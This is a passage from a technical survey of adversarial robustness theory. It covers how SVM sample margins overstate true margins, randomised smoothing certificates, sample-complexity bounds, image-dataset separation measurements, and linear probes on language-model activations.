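The sample margin can be larger than the true margin in one distance and smaller in another. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the boundary x₁ = 0 has a radius of 6 at every point. The fitted classifier has small weights on 999 noise coordinates, and their absolute values add up to about 15, so its per-coordinate radius is only about 0.47 at the training points and 0.31 at the average new point. In Euclidean distance, the sample margin is never below the true margin, because the SVM maximises the Euclidean margin. This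 need not hold for other distances computed from the same fit.

Clarysse and colleagues themselves consider shifts of the first coordinate only. Under such shifts the average new point can move by 6 before its prediction changes. At a radius of 4.5 the robust loss is 2%, compared with 27% when shifts of the same length may go in any direction. (Their main theorem is that training against such shifts can make a classifier less robust when samples are few.)

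More training data reduce both errors. With 200 points, the noise margin is 2, the sample margin is 6.3, and 99% of new points lie at least 5 from the boundary. With more than about 2,000 points, the noise coordinates alone usually can't separate the classes. Any weight on the noise coordinates then reduces the smallest signed distance, so the SVM returns exactly the boundary x₁ = 0.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

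Image classifiers show the same problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a neural network that classifies handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of test images, its prediction was correct and provably could not change if each pixel changed by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit so that people would read them as a different digit. The network's prediction matched the human label on 60% to 63% of the images altered by an automated procedure, and on 12% of those altered by hand.

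The certificates correctly established that the prediction was constant within each ball. But if the true label changes within a ball, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in it, and a larger certified radius only adds to the inputs it gets wrong. A certified accuracy of 87% includes all these errors as successes, because it is calculated as if the original label applied throughout the ball.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small shifts were more vulnerable than undefended ones to alterations that change the correct label. Training for robustness can make a network insensitive to changes that matter to people.

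Defenders of certification have replied that robustness to small shifts was never meant to be sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), where ℓp is the family of distances that includes the three above, describes this robustness as a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical. The paper also argues that certificates end the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence, and that accuracy and certified robustness may not fundamentally conflict.

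The example with the first coordinate at ±6 is consistent with both positions, depending on the radius. Below 6 there is no conflict, because a classifier with the boundary x₁ = 0 gives the correct label everywhere within that distance of every point. Above 6 a conflict is unavoidable. The population can produce two points 12 apart with identical noise and opposite labels, so balls of radius greater than 6 around them overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to an input in the overlap. The training set contains no such pair. Its points are typically about 45 apart because of the noise, so balls of radius 7.4 around all 50 do not touch, and you cannot tell from the sample that this radius is too large.

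Cullen and colleagues are more sceptical than the defenders. They think the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other security measures, although current certificates cover only some kinds of change. Rotating an image slightly, for example, may shift its pixel values far beyond any certified radius. They also think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information users can act on. That seems too strong for a linear classifier when the size of shifts has a known limit. If that limit is below the certified radius of the clean input, the certificate shows that a shift cannot change the prediction. Measuring how often such predictions are right requires labelled data.

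### Randomised smoothing

Certificates for large neural networks often come from randomised smoothing, which estimates the radius by sampling. The resulting guarantee is statistical and is easy to confuse with a guarantee about new data.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier most often gives to the noisy copies. Let p be the probability of that class. With two classes, the smoothed prediction is constant within a radius of

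s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used above, so that Φ⁻¹(0.975), for example, is 1.96.

The proof uses the base classifier with this p whose probability falls the most under a given shift δ. That classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the shift. The shift reduces its probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below the radius. Every other base classifier with this p keeps at least this much probability.

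If the base classifier is linear, smoothing changes neither its predictions nor its radius. The noise along w has standard deviation s, so a noisy copy of an input at distance D from the boundary stays on the same side with probability p = Φ(D/s). The certified radius is then s · Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/s)) = D. Smoothing a linear SVM therefore leaves an overstated margin unchanged.

In practice p is unknown. Cohen and colleagues run the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input, typically 100,000, and replace p with a lower confidence bound computed from the counts. The resulting radius is valid for the smoothed classifier with probability at least 1 − α. That probability is only over the random noise draws, with the base classifier and the input held fixed, so the guarantee does not cover how the result would change with a different training set.

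The two sampling errors also differ in direction. Drawing too few training points inflates the sample margin, whereas drawing too few noisy copies reduces the reported radius. The second error is safe because the lower confidence bound makes the reported radii smaller than the true ones with high probability (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022).

Applying the method to a training point from the worked example shows both errors. The point lies 7.4 from the fitted boundary. With s = 2 and 100,000 noisy copies, about ten copies fall on the other side. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is 0.99976, which gives a radius of 7.0. Correcting for the finite number of draws lowers the radius by 0.4, but it still exceeds the true margin of 6. More draws would bring it closer to 7.4, because the method measures distance to the fitted boundary rather than the true one.

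With s = 1, all the copies agree, and the reported radius is only 3.8 because 100,000 draws cannot certify a larger one at this confidence. The limit is 3.8s for any classifier, including an SVM trained on a million points or a classifier that gives the same answer to every possible input.

Some variants choose a different s for each input, so that inputs far from the boundary can get larger radii. Súkeník and colleagues found that these methods lacked formal guarantees, because the original proof assumes a constant s. In high dimensions, s can vary only very slowly from one input to the next. For a small colour photograph with p = 0.999, their theorem rules out certifying any neighbouring input whose s is more than about 5% smaller.

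Held-out data can reduce the computation needed to certify an input by smoothing, without changing what is certified. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict p, so certifying an input requires no noise draws. A separate calibration set determines how much to subtract from the prediction so that the result stays below the true p with high probability. Certification requires no labels, and it guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within the radius.

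Cohen and colleagues also report a figure for new inputs. One smoothed network was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of a sample of 500 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This figure estimates coverage, and it depends on the labels of the test images as well as on the certificates. With 500 images, its sampling error is about 4 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence.

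## How many samples a robust linear classifier needs

In the ±6 example, the SVM trained on 50 points made almost no errors, but 97% of new points lay closer to its boundary than the true margin. Robustness at a radius near the true margin requires more samples than accuracy does because far fewer boundaries achieve it.

In the one-dimensional example with γ = 0.1, any boundary in the gap classifies all points correctly, but only boundaries between −0.05 and 0.05 are at least 0.05 from every point, and only the boundary at 0 is at least 0.1 from every point. With 50 training points per class, the fitted boundary is almost always in the gap and falls outside ±0.05 in only about 0.3% of samples. It is practically never exactly at 0, so nearly every sample gives a positive robust loss at radius 0.1, with an average of 0.5%. Finding the middle of the gap requires training points near the edges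 of the classes, which a learner doesn't need to place a boundary somewhere in the gap.

### A lower bound that grows with the dimension

A linear boundary in d dimensions has d adjustable numbers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to find the middle of the gap between the classes can grow in proportion to d. They call a population linearly r-separable if some linear boundary has a robust loss of zero at radius r. In Euclidean distance, this means r is at most the true margin γ. They also use the ratio ρ, which is the population's diameter (the largest distance between any two of its points) divided by γ.

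Their Theorem 14 holds for any radius r and any upper limit on ρ, provided the limit is greater than 20. The limit excludes populations clustered around a line. For every learning algorithm and every sample size n, some linearly r-separable population within the limit gives an expected robust loss of at least a constant times d/n, where d is the dimension. But on all such populations, the hard-margin SVM has an expected error rate of at most a constant times ρ²/n, regardless of dimension.

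The proof uses d parallel line segments, each 4.5r long in Euclidean distance. Negative points fill the lower part of each segment and positive points fill the upper part, with a gap of about 2r between them. The ratio ρ is about 7.8. Only the boundary through the midpoints of all d gaps keeps a distance of r from every point, and the midpoints are at slightly different heights, which the learner is not given.

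Each segment receives about n/d training points, so the point nearest the edge of a gap is typically a fraction d/n of the segment's length from that edge. The learner cannot locate the midpoint more precisely than that. If its boundary is off by this fraction, a similar fraction of the segment's points lies within r of the boundary, and averaging over the segments gives a robust loss of order d/n. Accuracy only requires the boundary to pass somewhere through each gap, which takes up almost half of the segment.

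The proof covers fewer cases than the theorem, since it applies only to algorithms that output a linear boundary and only to large samples. In Euclidean distance, the proof allows the midpoints to vary by at most about 1/d³ of a segment's length. The fraction d/n is smaller than 1/d³ only when n is at least of order d⁴, which is 100 million samples in 100 dimensions.

A simpler population gives the same rate for n ≥ d. As in Zhang's example, we consider boundaries through the origin and multiply each data point by its label. The product is one of d rare points, each with probability 1/n, and otherwise (2, 0, …, 0). Rare point i has a 1 in the first coordinate, either +1 or −1 in coordinate i of the remaining d, and zeros elsewhere. These signs are fixed for the population but not given to the learner.

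The true margin is √(1 + 1/d). The leading coordinate contributes at most 1 to a rare point's distance, so a boundary can reach the true margin at rare point i only if its weight on coordinate i has the right sign. A sample misses any given rare point with probability about 37%, and the learner must then guess the sign. Therefore, for any learner that outputs such a boundary, there is a choice of signs for which the expected robust loss at the true margin is at least about 0.18·d/n.

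If a rare point is missing from the training sample, the SVM gives its coordinate zero weight. The SVM still classifies every point correctly in this example, but its robust loss at the true margin is about 0.37·d/n. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, about 3.7% of new points lie closer to the boundary than the true margin of 1.005. These points are about 0.99 from the boundary, so the robust loss at radius 0.98 is practically zero.

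### A matching upper bound for the SVM

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not give an upper bound for the hard-margin SVM at radii up to γ, but one follows from two facts established above. If r is at most γ, it is also at most γ̂, so every new point with a signed distance below r falls inside the sample margin. The exchange identity limits the expected share of such points, which gives

expected robust loss at any radius up to γ ≤ (d + 1)/(n + 1).

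*Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) bounds the ordinary error rate similarly, using the fact that at most d + 1 training points determine the SVM's boundary.

About 20(d + 1) samples thus guarantee an expected robust loss of at most 5% at the full true margin. No other way of choosing a linear boundary can improve on the order d/n in general, as the example of the simpler population demonstrates. The SVM achieves this rate without adversarial training (training on inputs shifted to cause errors). The derivation applies only to Euclidean distance, because γ̂ can be smaller than the true margin when the limit on the shift applies to each coordinate separately.

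The bound requires r ≤ γ, which a user cannot check from data. Without that assumption, the earlier limit of (d + 2)/(n + 1) still applies to the joint probability that the sample margin is at least r and a new point lies closer than r. If only 1% of samples have a margin of at least r, this limit can hold even if new points often lie closer than r in those samples.

### When the classes have margin to spare

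The dimension matters much less if r is clearly smaller than γ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues enlarge each class to include every shift of its points by at most r, and define the robust margin as the true margin of the enlarged classes. For Euclidean distance, the robust margin equals γ − r.

Their algorithm adapts the perceptron, an older method that corrects its weights after each mistake. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the training points once:

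1. It shifts the point by r in the direction that most reduces y(w·x). For Euclidean shifts, this is straight towards or across the current boundary.
2. If the shifted point z is on the wrong side or on the boundary, it adds yz to w. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

The number of corrections has a limit that does not involve d. Suppose the best boundary passes through the origin, with unit direction u, and no shifted point lies farther than R from the origin. Each correction raises w·u by at least γ − r. It raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the algorithm makes a correction only when y(w·z) is zero or negative. After t corrections,

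t(γ − r) ≤ w·u ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√t,

so t is at most R²/(γ − r)².

Now run the algorithm on n + 1 random points. A correction at a given point means that the classifier trained on the earlier points was not robust there. If training instead stops after a random number of points between 0 and n, the expected robust loss at radius r is therefore at most

R² / ((γ − r)²(n + 1)).

Theorem 19 extends this to boundaries that need not pass through the origin, at the cost of a constant factor.

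The ordinary SVM also has a guarantee of this kind. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) uses convex duality to bound the SVM's errors at left-out training points, and duality also leads to a robust version. For boundaries through the origin, the SVM fitted to n + 1 points has w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, with nonnegative weights αᵢ that sum to 1/γ̂². Let sᵢ be the amount by which point i falls short of its constraint y(w·x) ≥ 1 when the SVM is refitted without it. Leaving the point out lowers ‖w‖² by at most αᵢ²‖xᵢ‖², and restoring its constraint raises ‖w‖² by at least sᵢ²/‖xᵢ‖². Hence sᵢ ≤ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖².

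If no data point lies farther than D from the origin, the shortfalls add up to at most D²/γ̂², and so to at most D²/γ². A left-out point closer than r to the boundary has a shortfall above 1 − r/γ, so there are at most D²/(γ(γ − r)) such points. By the exchange argument,

expected robust loss of the SVM at radius r ≤ D² / (γ(γ − r)(n + 1)).

For a true margin of 1 and D = 5 (so R = 5 + r), the two bounds guarantee an expected robust loss of at most 5% at the following sample sizes.

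| Radius r | Spare margin γ − r | Samples, adversarial perceptron | Samples, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 70,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.2 million | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The numbers do not depend on the dimension. At r = 1, only the dimension-based bound remains, and it requires about 20d samples in d dimensions, or 200,000 in 10,000 dimensions. Giving up a tenth of the true margin reduces that requirement to 5,000. These are guarantees, so the actual losses may be much lower, and the perceptron need not perform worse than the SVM in practice.

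The adversarial perceptron has an advantage for other kinds of shifts, because it trains against the shifts that will occur. But if each coordinate can shift by up to r, the whole shift can have a Euclidean length of up to r√d. R depends on this length, so the bound can still depend on the dimension d.

### Overlapping classes

Earlier work found that robustness needs more data in populations where the classes overlap, but it measured different gaps. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), and an adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε.

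A linear classifier can reach an error rate of 1% with a single training point if its weight vector w is that point multiplied by its label, but a robust classifier needs more points. If w is the average of n such products, a new point lies on average √d/√(1 + σ²/n) from the boundary. The adversary can move it towards the boundary by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖, which is about 0.8ε√d if the entries of w look like Gaussian noise. When n is much smaller than σ², the average distance exceeds this shift only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

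Schmidt and colleagues prove that a sample of this order is sufficient for a robust loss of 1%, for ε up to 1/4, and that it is nearly necessary. If θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm, including those that output nonlinear classifiers, has an expected robust loss of almost 50%, which is about the same as that of a classifier that ignores its input.

In their other model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class template slightly more than half the time. One training sample is again enough for an error rate of 1%. A linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d samples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one sample is then enough for robustness too. A linear classifier may therefore need many samples even when a single sample contains enough information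 for robust classification.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, allow any covariance and a wide range of shifts. They measure the excess robust loss, which is the amount by which a classifier's robust loss exceeds the lowest possible one. For classes with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the lowest possible robust loss at Euclidean radius r is Φ(r − ‖μ‖). The adversary in effect moves each mean a distance r closer to the boundary. Dan and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess is of order

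e^(−(‖μ‖ − r)²/2) · d/n,

apart from lower-order factors. At r = 0 this is the rate for ordinary errors. Robustness thus leaves the dependence on d/n unchanged and multiplies the excess by e^((‖μ‖² − (‖μ‖ − r)²)/2).

For ‖μ‖ = 2 and r = 1, the factor is 4.5. With ten samples per dimension, a classifier based on the sample mean has an error rate about 0.14 percentage points above the minimum of 2.3%, and a robust loss about 0.6 points above the minimum of 15.9%. For ‖μ‖ = 6 and r = 3, the factor is about 730,000 because ordinary errors are extremely rare, but the lowest possible robust loss is only 0.13%.

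Bhattacharjee and colleagues object to using Dan and colleagues' result for well-separated data because the gap in that result is roughly the ratio between the lowest robust loss and the lowest error rate, and both are zero in a linearly r-separable population. Moving the Gaussians far apart does not recover Theorem 14 either. If the lowest robust loss is about 1/n, so that a typical sample looks separated, the lower bound for Gaussians is only of order d/n².

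The direction of the means also matters when the adversary's shift is limited in each coordinate. Dan and colleagues compare two populations whose means have length 6 and which are equally easy to classify without an adversary. The adversary can shift each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If the mean is spread evenly over all coordinates, the adversary can cancel it completely, and no classifier can achieve a robust loss below 50%. If the mean lies entirely in one coordinate and d is large, the lowest robust loss is about one in a billion.

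When the classes overlap, the most accurate classifier may also differ from the most robust one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that for Gaussian classes of unequal size, no classifier minimises both the error rate and the robust loss. The two goals don't conflict in a linearly r-separable population, because the boundary with the true margin has zero error and zero robust loss.

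### General results from 2025 and 2026

Until recently, theoretical results had not ruled out that classifiers in general need far more samples to be robust than to be accurate. These results describe a family of classifiers by its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear boundaries, v = d + 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known sample requirements as exponential in v.

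*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a linear dependence. The method draws many random resamples of the training data, fits a classifier that minimizes robust loss on each, and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the family has zero robust loss, the method reaches a robust loss of order v/n with high probability, for any set of allowed shifts known to the learner.

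Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently obtained the same rate by voting over classifiers trained on all subsets of the data. Their proof, like the exchange argument, leaves out one point at a time. If the vote fails at a left-out point under some shift, so do at least half of the classifiers trained without that point, while every classifier trained with it succeeds there. With q such failures, at least a sixteenth of all the classifiers each fail at a fifth or more of the q points, and each of these classifiers was trained without any of the points where it fails. Only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets lack a given fifth of the q points, and the VC dimension limits how many different patterns of failure can occur, so q is at most 60v.

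For linear boundaries and Euclidean shifts, this adds little to the SVM's bound, which allows d + 1 failures instead of 60(d + 1). Unlike the SVM's guarantee, though, the rate also holds for other shifts, such as those limited in each coordinate. But a majority vote over linear boundaries is generally not linear, so the simple formula for the certified radius no longer applies.

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness requires no additional samples when a guarantee must hold for every population. This is compatible with Theorem 14 because ordinary learning also needs on the order of d/n in the worst case. A gap appears only among populations with a wide margin, where accuracy requires fewer samples. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that the additional sample requirement Schmidt and colleagues found likewise applies to a specific kind of population.

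The result also covers overlapping classes. If L is the lowest robust loss in the family, the excess over L is at most of order √(Lv/n) + v/n, apart from a term for the confidence level. For L = 15.9% and ten samples per dimension, the square root term alone is about 13 percentage points before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The excess in the Gaussian example above was 0.6 points, so knowing the shape of the classes can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

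A classifier can also need fewer samples if it has to withstand only all but a small share of the possible shifts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a family of classifiers for which this takes no more samples than ordinary learning, however small that share is. For a linear boundary, this relaxation changes the task considerably, because random shifts in many dimensions hardly move a point towards the boundary. In 1,000 dimensions, a point at a distance of r/10 from the boundary withstands more than 99% of random shifts of length r.

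## The same overstatement in kernels, image datasets and network features

Most classifiers in use are not linear in their raw inputs, but many are linear in features computed from those inputs. An SVM fitted to such features still measures the gap between the convex hulls of the two classes' samples, so its sample margin cannot fall below the true margin if both are measured in feature space. A claim about disturbances of the input also requires converting distances between features into distances between inputs.

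### Kernels

A kernel SVM maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x) and separates the feature vectors with a flat boundary. Training needs only the products φ(x)·φ(x′), and a formula called the kernel supplies them. For the Gaussian kernel of width s,

φ(x)·φ(x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)).

The squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2·exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)). Since 1 − e^(−u) is at most u, the squared distance is at most ‖x − x′‖²/s². Shifting an input by δ therefore moves its feature vector by at most ‖δ‖/s. If the feature vector lies γ̂ from the boundary, no input shift shorter than sγ̂ can change the prediction.

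The certificate is valid, but it is based on the overstated sample margin. Suppose the classes occupy [0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1], the sample has one point per class, at 0.4 and −0.4, and s = 1. The sample margin in feature space is 0.37, which certifies an input radius of 0.37 at both training points. The true margin in feature space is at most 0.10, because the feature vectors of 0.1 and −0.1 are only 0.20 apart.

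With a very narrow kernel, the margin carries no information about the classes. If s is much smaller than the distances between training points, the products of different feature vectors are almost 0, so the vectors are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. As with nearly orthogonal noise, the closest points of the two hulls are then the plain averages of the two classes, at a squared distance of 4/n for n/2 points per class. The hulls are 2/√n apart, and

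γ̂ = 1/√n

for every balanced labelling, including one chosen by coin toss.

Meanwhile, if no single input has positive probability, the true margin tends to 0 as s shrinks. The squared length of a class's average feature vector equals the average kernel value between two random members of the class, which tends to 0. Both class averages therefore approach the origin, so the population hulls approach each other. For uniform classes on the two intervals above and s = 0.01, the true margin is at most 0.12, whereas ten balanced training points spaced at least 0.05 apart have a sample margin of 0.32.

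The classifier may still be accurate. If the kernel is very narrow and the boundary passes through the origin of the feature space, the classifier gives each new point the label of the nearest training point, which is often right. Its certificate, s/√n, is only 0.003 in this example. For a very wide kernel, sγ̂ approaches the sample margin of an ordinary linear SVM. Margins from kernels of different widths can therefore be compared only after they are converted into input distances.

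### Smallest distances between images

Researchers have also measured class separation without fitting a boundary, by finding the closest pair of examples with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to find out whether the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

They call a population r-separated if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and prove that some classifier has zero robust loss at radius r on any such population. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible point. A shift of at most r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. r-separation is a weaker requirement than a linear margin of r because the boundary need not be flat.

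The distances below are the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack radius is the usual one in robustness experiments.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance, training pairs | Half that distance ÷ attack radius | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training pairs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
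| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as three to seven times the attack radius. That range describes the full distance between classes, but their theorem uses r, which is half that distance and only 1.5 times the attack radius for SVHN. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the range of three to seven to r itself. It also claims this separation for any data points with different true labels, although the measurements cover only the sampled images.

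Like γ̂, the smallest distance between sampled pairs can fall but never rise as data are added, so it is never below the smallest distance in the population. The higher minima between test and training images do not show that the gap is real, because there are fewer such pairs. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images before computing the minimum: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. With the duplicates included, the minimum is 0. They also excluded a few images from Restricted ImageNet, including three duplicate pairs with conflicting labels.

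Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the population. They argue that close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should be possible. The exchange argument supports their claim that such pairs are rare. A new example lowers the minimum distance between classes only if it belongs to the closest pair among all n + 1 examples, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1). For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the expected number of test images closer than 0.212 to a training image of another class is at most 0.4, and none were observed.

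A distance of twice the attack radius between classes is not in itself evidence that they have real structure, because images with thousands of pixel values are usually far from one another. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, randomly labelled training images are still more than twice the attack radius apart, even though no classifier could predict such labels for new images. The true labels do give larger minimum distances, so the classes have real structure.

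To show that suitable networks exist, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack. Their best network trained without that access reached 52%. The measured distances are compatible with a robust classifier for the sampled images, but they do not show how to find one from training data alone. One reason, according to *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), is that even in well-separated classes, an example can be closer to another class than to the rest of its own.

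Later work has nevertheless used the finding to justify assuming that classes are separated. *OCCAM* (2024) makes this assumption for Tiny ImageNet, despite finding four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 images. These duplicates have little effect on the average error rate, but they rule out a guarantee for every input.

### When the gap between classes is known

In synthetic data, researchers can set the gap between classes. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, placed two classes on separate concentric spheres in ten dimensions. They trained small neural networks on 500 points, allowing Euclidean shifts of up to 4. They used adversarial training and certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the robust loss.

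As the gap between the spheres shrank, certified training fell behind adversarial training by up to 30 percentage points in error rate and 35 in robust loss. The researchers suggest that the cause is how certified training computes its limit. It replaces the set of outputs that a shift can produce with a larger, simpler set. When the gap is narrow, the larger set can cross the correct boundary, so training penalises a boundary that is good enough.

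They describe 500 points in ten dimensions as a large sample, but it can be too small to show the true gap between classes. Suppose the two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, with 250 random points on each. The closest pair from different classes is typically about 0.4 apart, four times the true gap of 0.1. Someone who knew only the sample would therefore expect much more room for certified training than there is.

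### Linear probes on language models

Researchers often fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to a language model's activations (the numbers a layer computes for a given text) to find out what the model represents internally. A layer often has thousands of activations, while there may be only hundreds of labelled texts. A probe can then usually separate the training texts perfectly, however they are labelled.

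Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks intended to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They fitted logistic regression to the 5,120 activations of one layer of the model Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 100% in five-fold cross-validation, which tests each probe on questions it was not fitted to.

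Each fit used about 600 questions, or 0.12 samples per dimension. If the features were independent and had equal variance, 600 points randomly labelled as two classes would have a sample margin of about 2.7 standard deviations. So a wide margin would not be evidence that the activations encode the type of reasoning. The held-out accuracy does show that they contain information that predicts the label.

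The separation may reflect the format of the questions, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. The test cannot establish this, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also removes any linear trace of the type of reasoning. Cross-validation doesn't help, since the held-out questions have the same correspondence.

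Held-out accuracy guards against separation produced by noise. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 sets of activations from each of three models that process images and text, reduced the activations to 128 dimensions, and fitted the same kind of probe. Held-out accuracy averaged 48% to 49%, and no layer exceeded 53%. The best layers reached at least 99% when the task was to tell inputs with an image from inputs without one. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes can score highly even on random control tasks. That can happen if each word keeps its random label and the same words recur in the test data.

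Test accuracy can differ widely between datasets even when the training data are nearly separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to six language models and six datasets, and reports that the labelled activations are often nearly separable. With a penalty on ‖w‖ tuned on validation data, test accuracy at the best layer was about 99% to 100% on the Cities dataset, but only 72% to 75% on Common.

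Gao and colleagues also measured how much a probe's direction depends on the sample by repeatedly dropping a fifth of the data and refitting the probe. With a fixed penalty, the typical cosine between two fitted directions was 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. Tuning the penalty raised it to 0.90. Two fits that share most of their data can therefore have quite different boundaries, and each sample margin applies only to its own boundary.

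*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used SVMs to classify statements as true, false or neither in 16 language models. Each of its three datasets contains between 6,903 and 8,500 statements. In 5,120 dimensions, even the largest would be below Cover's threshold of about 10,240 for random labels. The SVMs performed well on new statements from the same dataset but less well on the other datasets.

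Probes trained only on true and false statements also failed on statements about invented cities, medicines and words, often placing them confidently in one of the two classes. A large distance from the boundary is therefore no evidence that the label is correct for an input from outside the training population. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise reject an SVM's raw signed distances as a measure of confidence.

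### Distance between activations and distance between inputs

The distance from an activation vector to a probe's boundary is the length of the shortest change to the activations that can alter the probe's output, so any shorter change is guaranteed to leave the output the same. Researchers change activations in practice when they steer a model, adding a vector to its activations to alter its behaviour.

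The model's behaviour need not change with it. Sahoo and colleagues steered the model along the difference between the average activations of two question types, and compared the result with steering along 20 random directions of equal length. Accuracy recovered to 40% with the chosen direction and to an average of 32% with the random ones. About five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

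Even as a distance between activations, the margin depends on an arbitrary scale. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that any invertible affine change of coordinates preserves linear separability. Such a change can still alter distances. For example, multiplying one layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the margin ten times as wide without changing the network's output.

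Converting a distance between activations into a distance between inputs requires a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the activations can move per unit of change in the input. A distance D between an activation vector and the boundary then certifies an input radius of D/L. For the Gaussian kernel, L = 1/s, which gives the certificate sγ̂. Brau and colleagues explain that standard language models have no such constant, because their attention layers can respond to a change in the input at an unlimited rate. Text also changes by whole words or characters, and the same paper describes a certificate for other text classifiers that counts edits instead of measuring distance. A probe's margin does not provide a certificate of that kind.

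### Margins of whole networks

For a network that classifies images, the counterpart of the margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. The certified radius in Euclidean distance is that difference divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The factor √2 arises because the two scores can move in opposite directions.

The lead alone does not measure robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. In ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the lead was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a lead of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

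Underestimating L can also overstate the radius. A common numerical method approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Multiplying upper bounds on the constants of all the layers avoids this, but usually gives radii far smaller than the true ones.

Even with a correct L, large radii on training images do not guarantee large radii on new ones. Yang and colleagues measured the share of images that a network still classified correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to the attack radius. This share estimates coverage at that radius, but may be too high because an attack can miss a shift that would succeed. Adversarial training gave the following results.

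| Dataset | Attack radius | Training images correct under attack | Test images correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 90.5% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.5% | 43.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference is 50 percentage points under attack but only 16 without an attack. Most of the difference under attack therefore comes from test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but places too close to a boundary, as happens with the linear SVM fitted to few samples.

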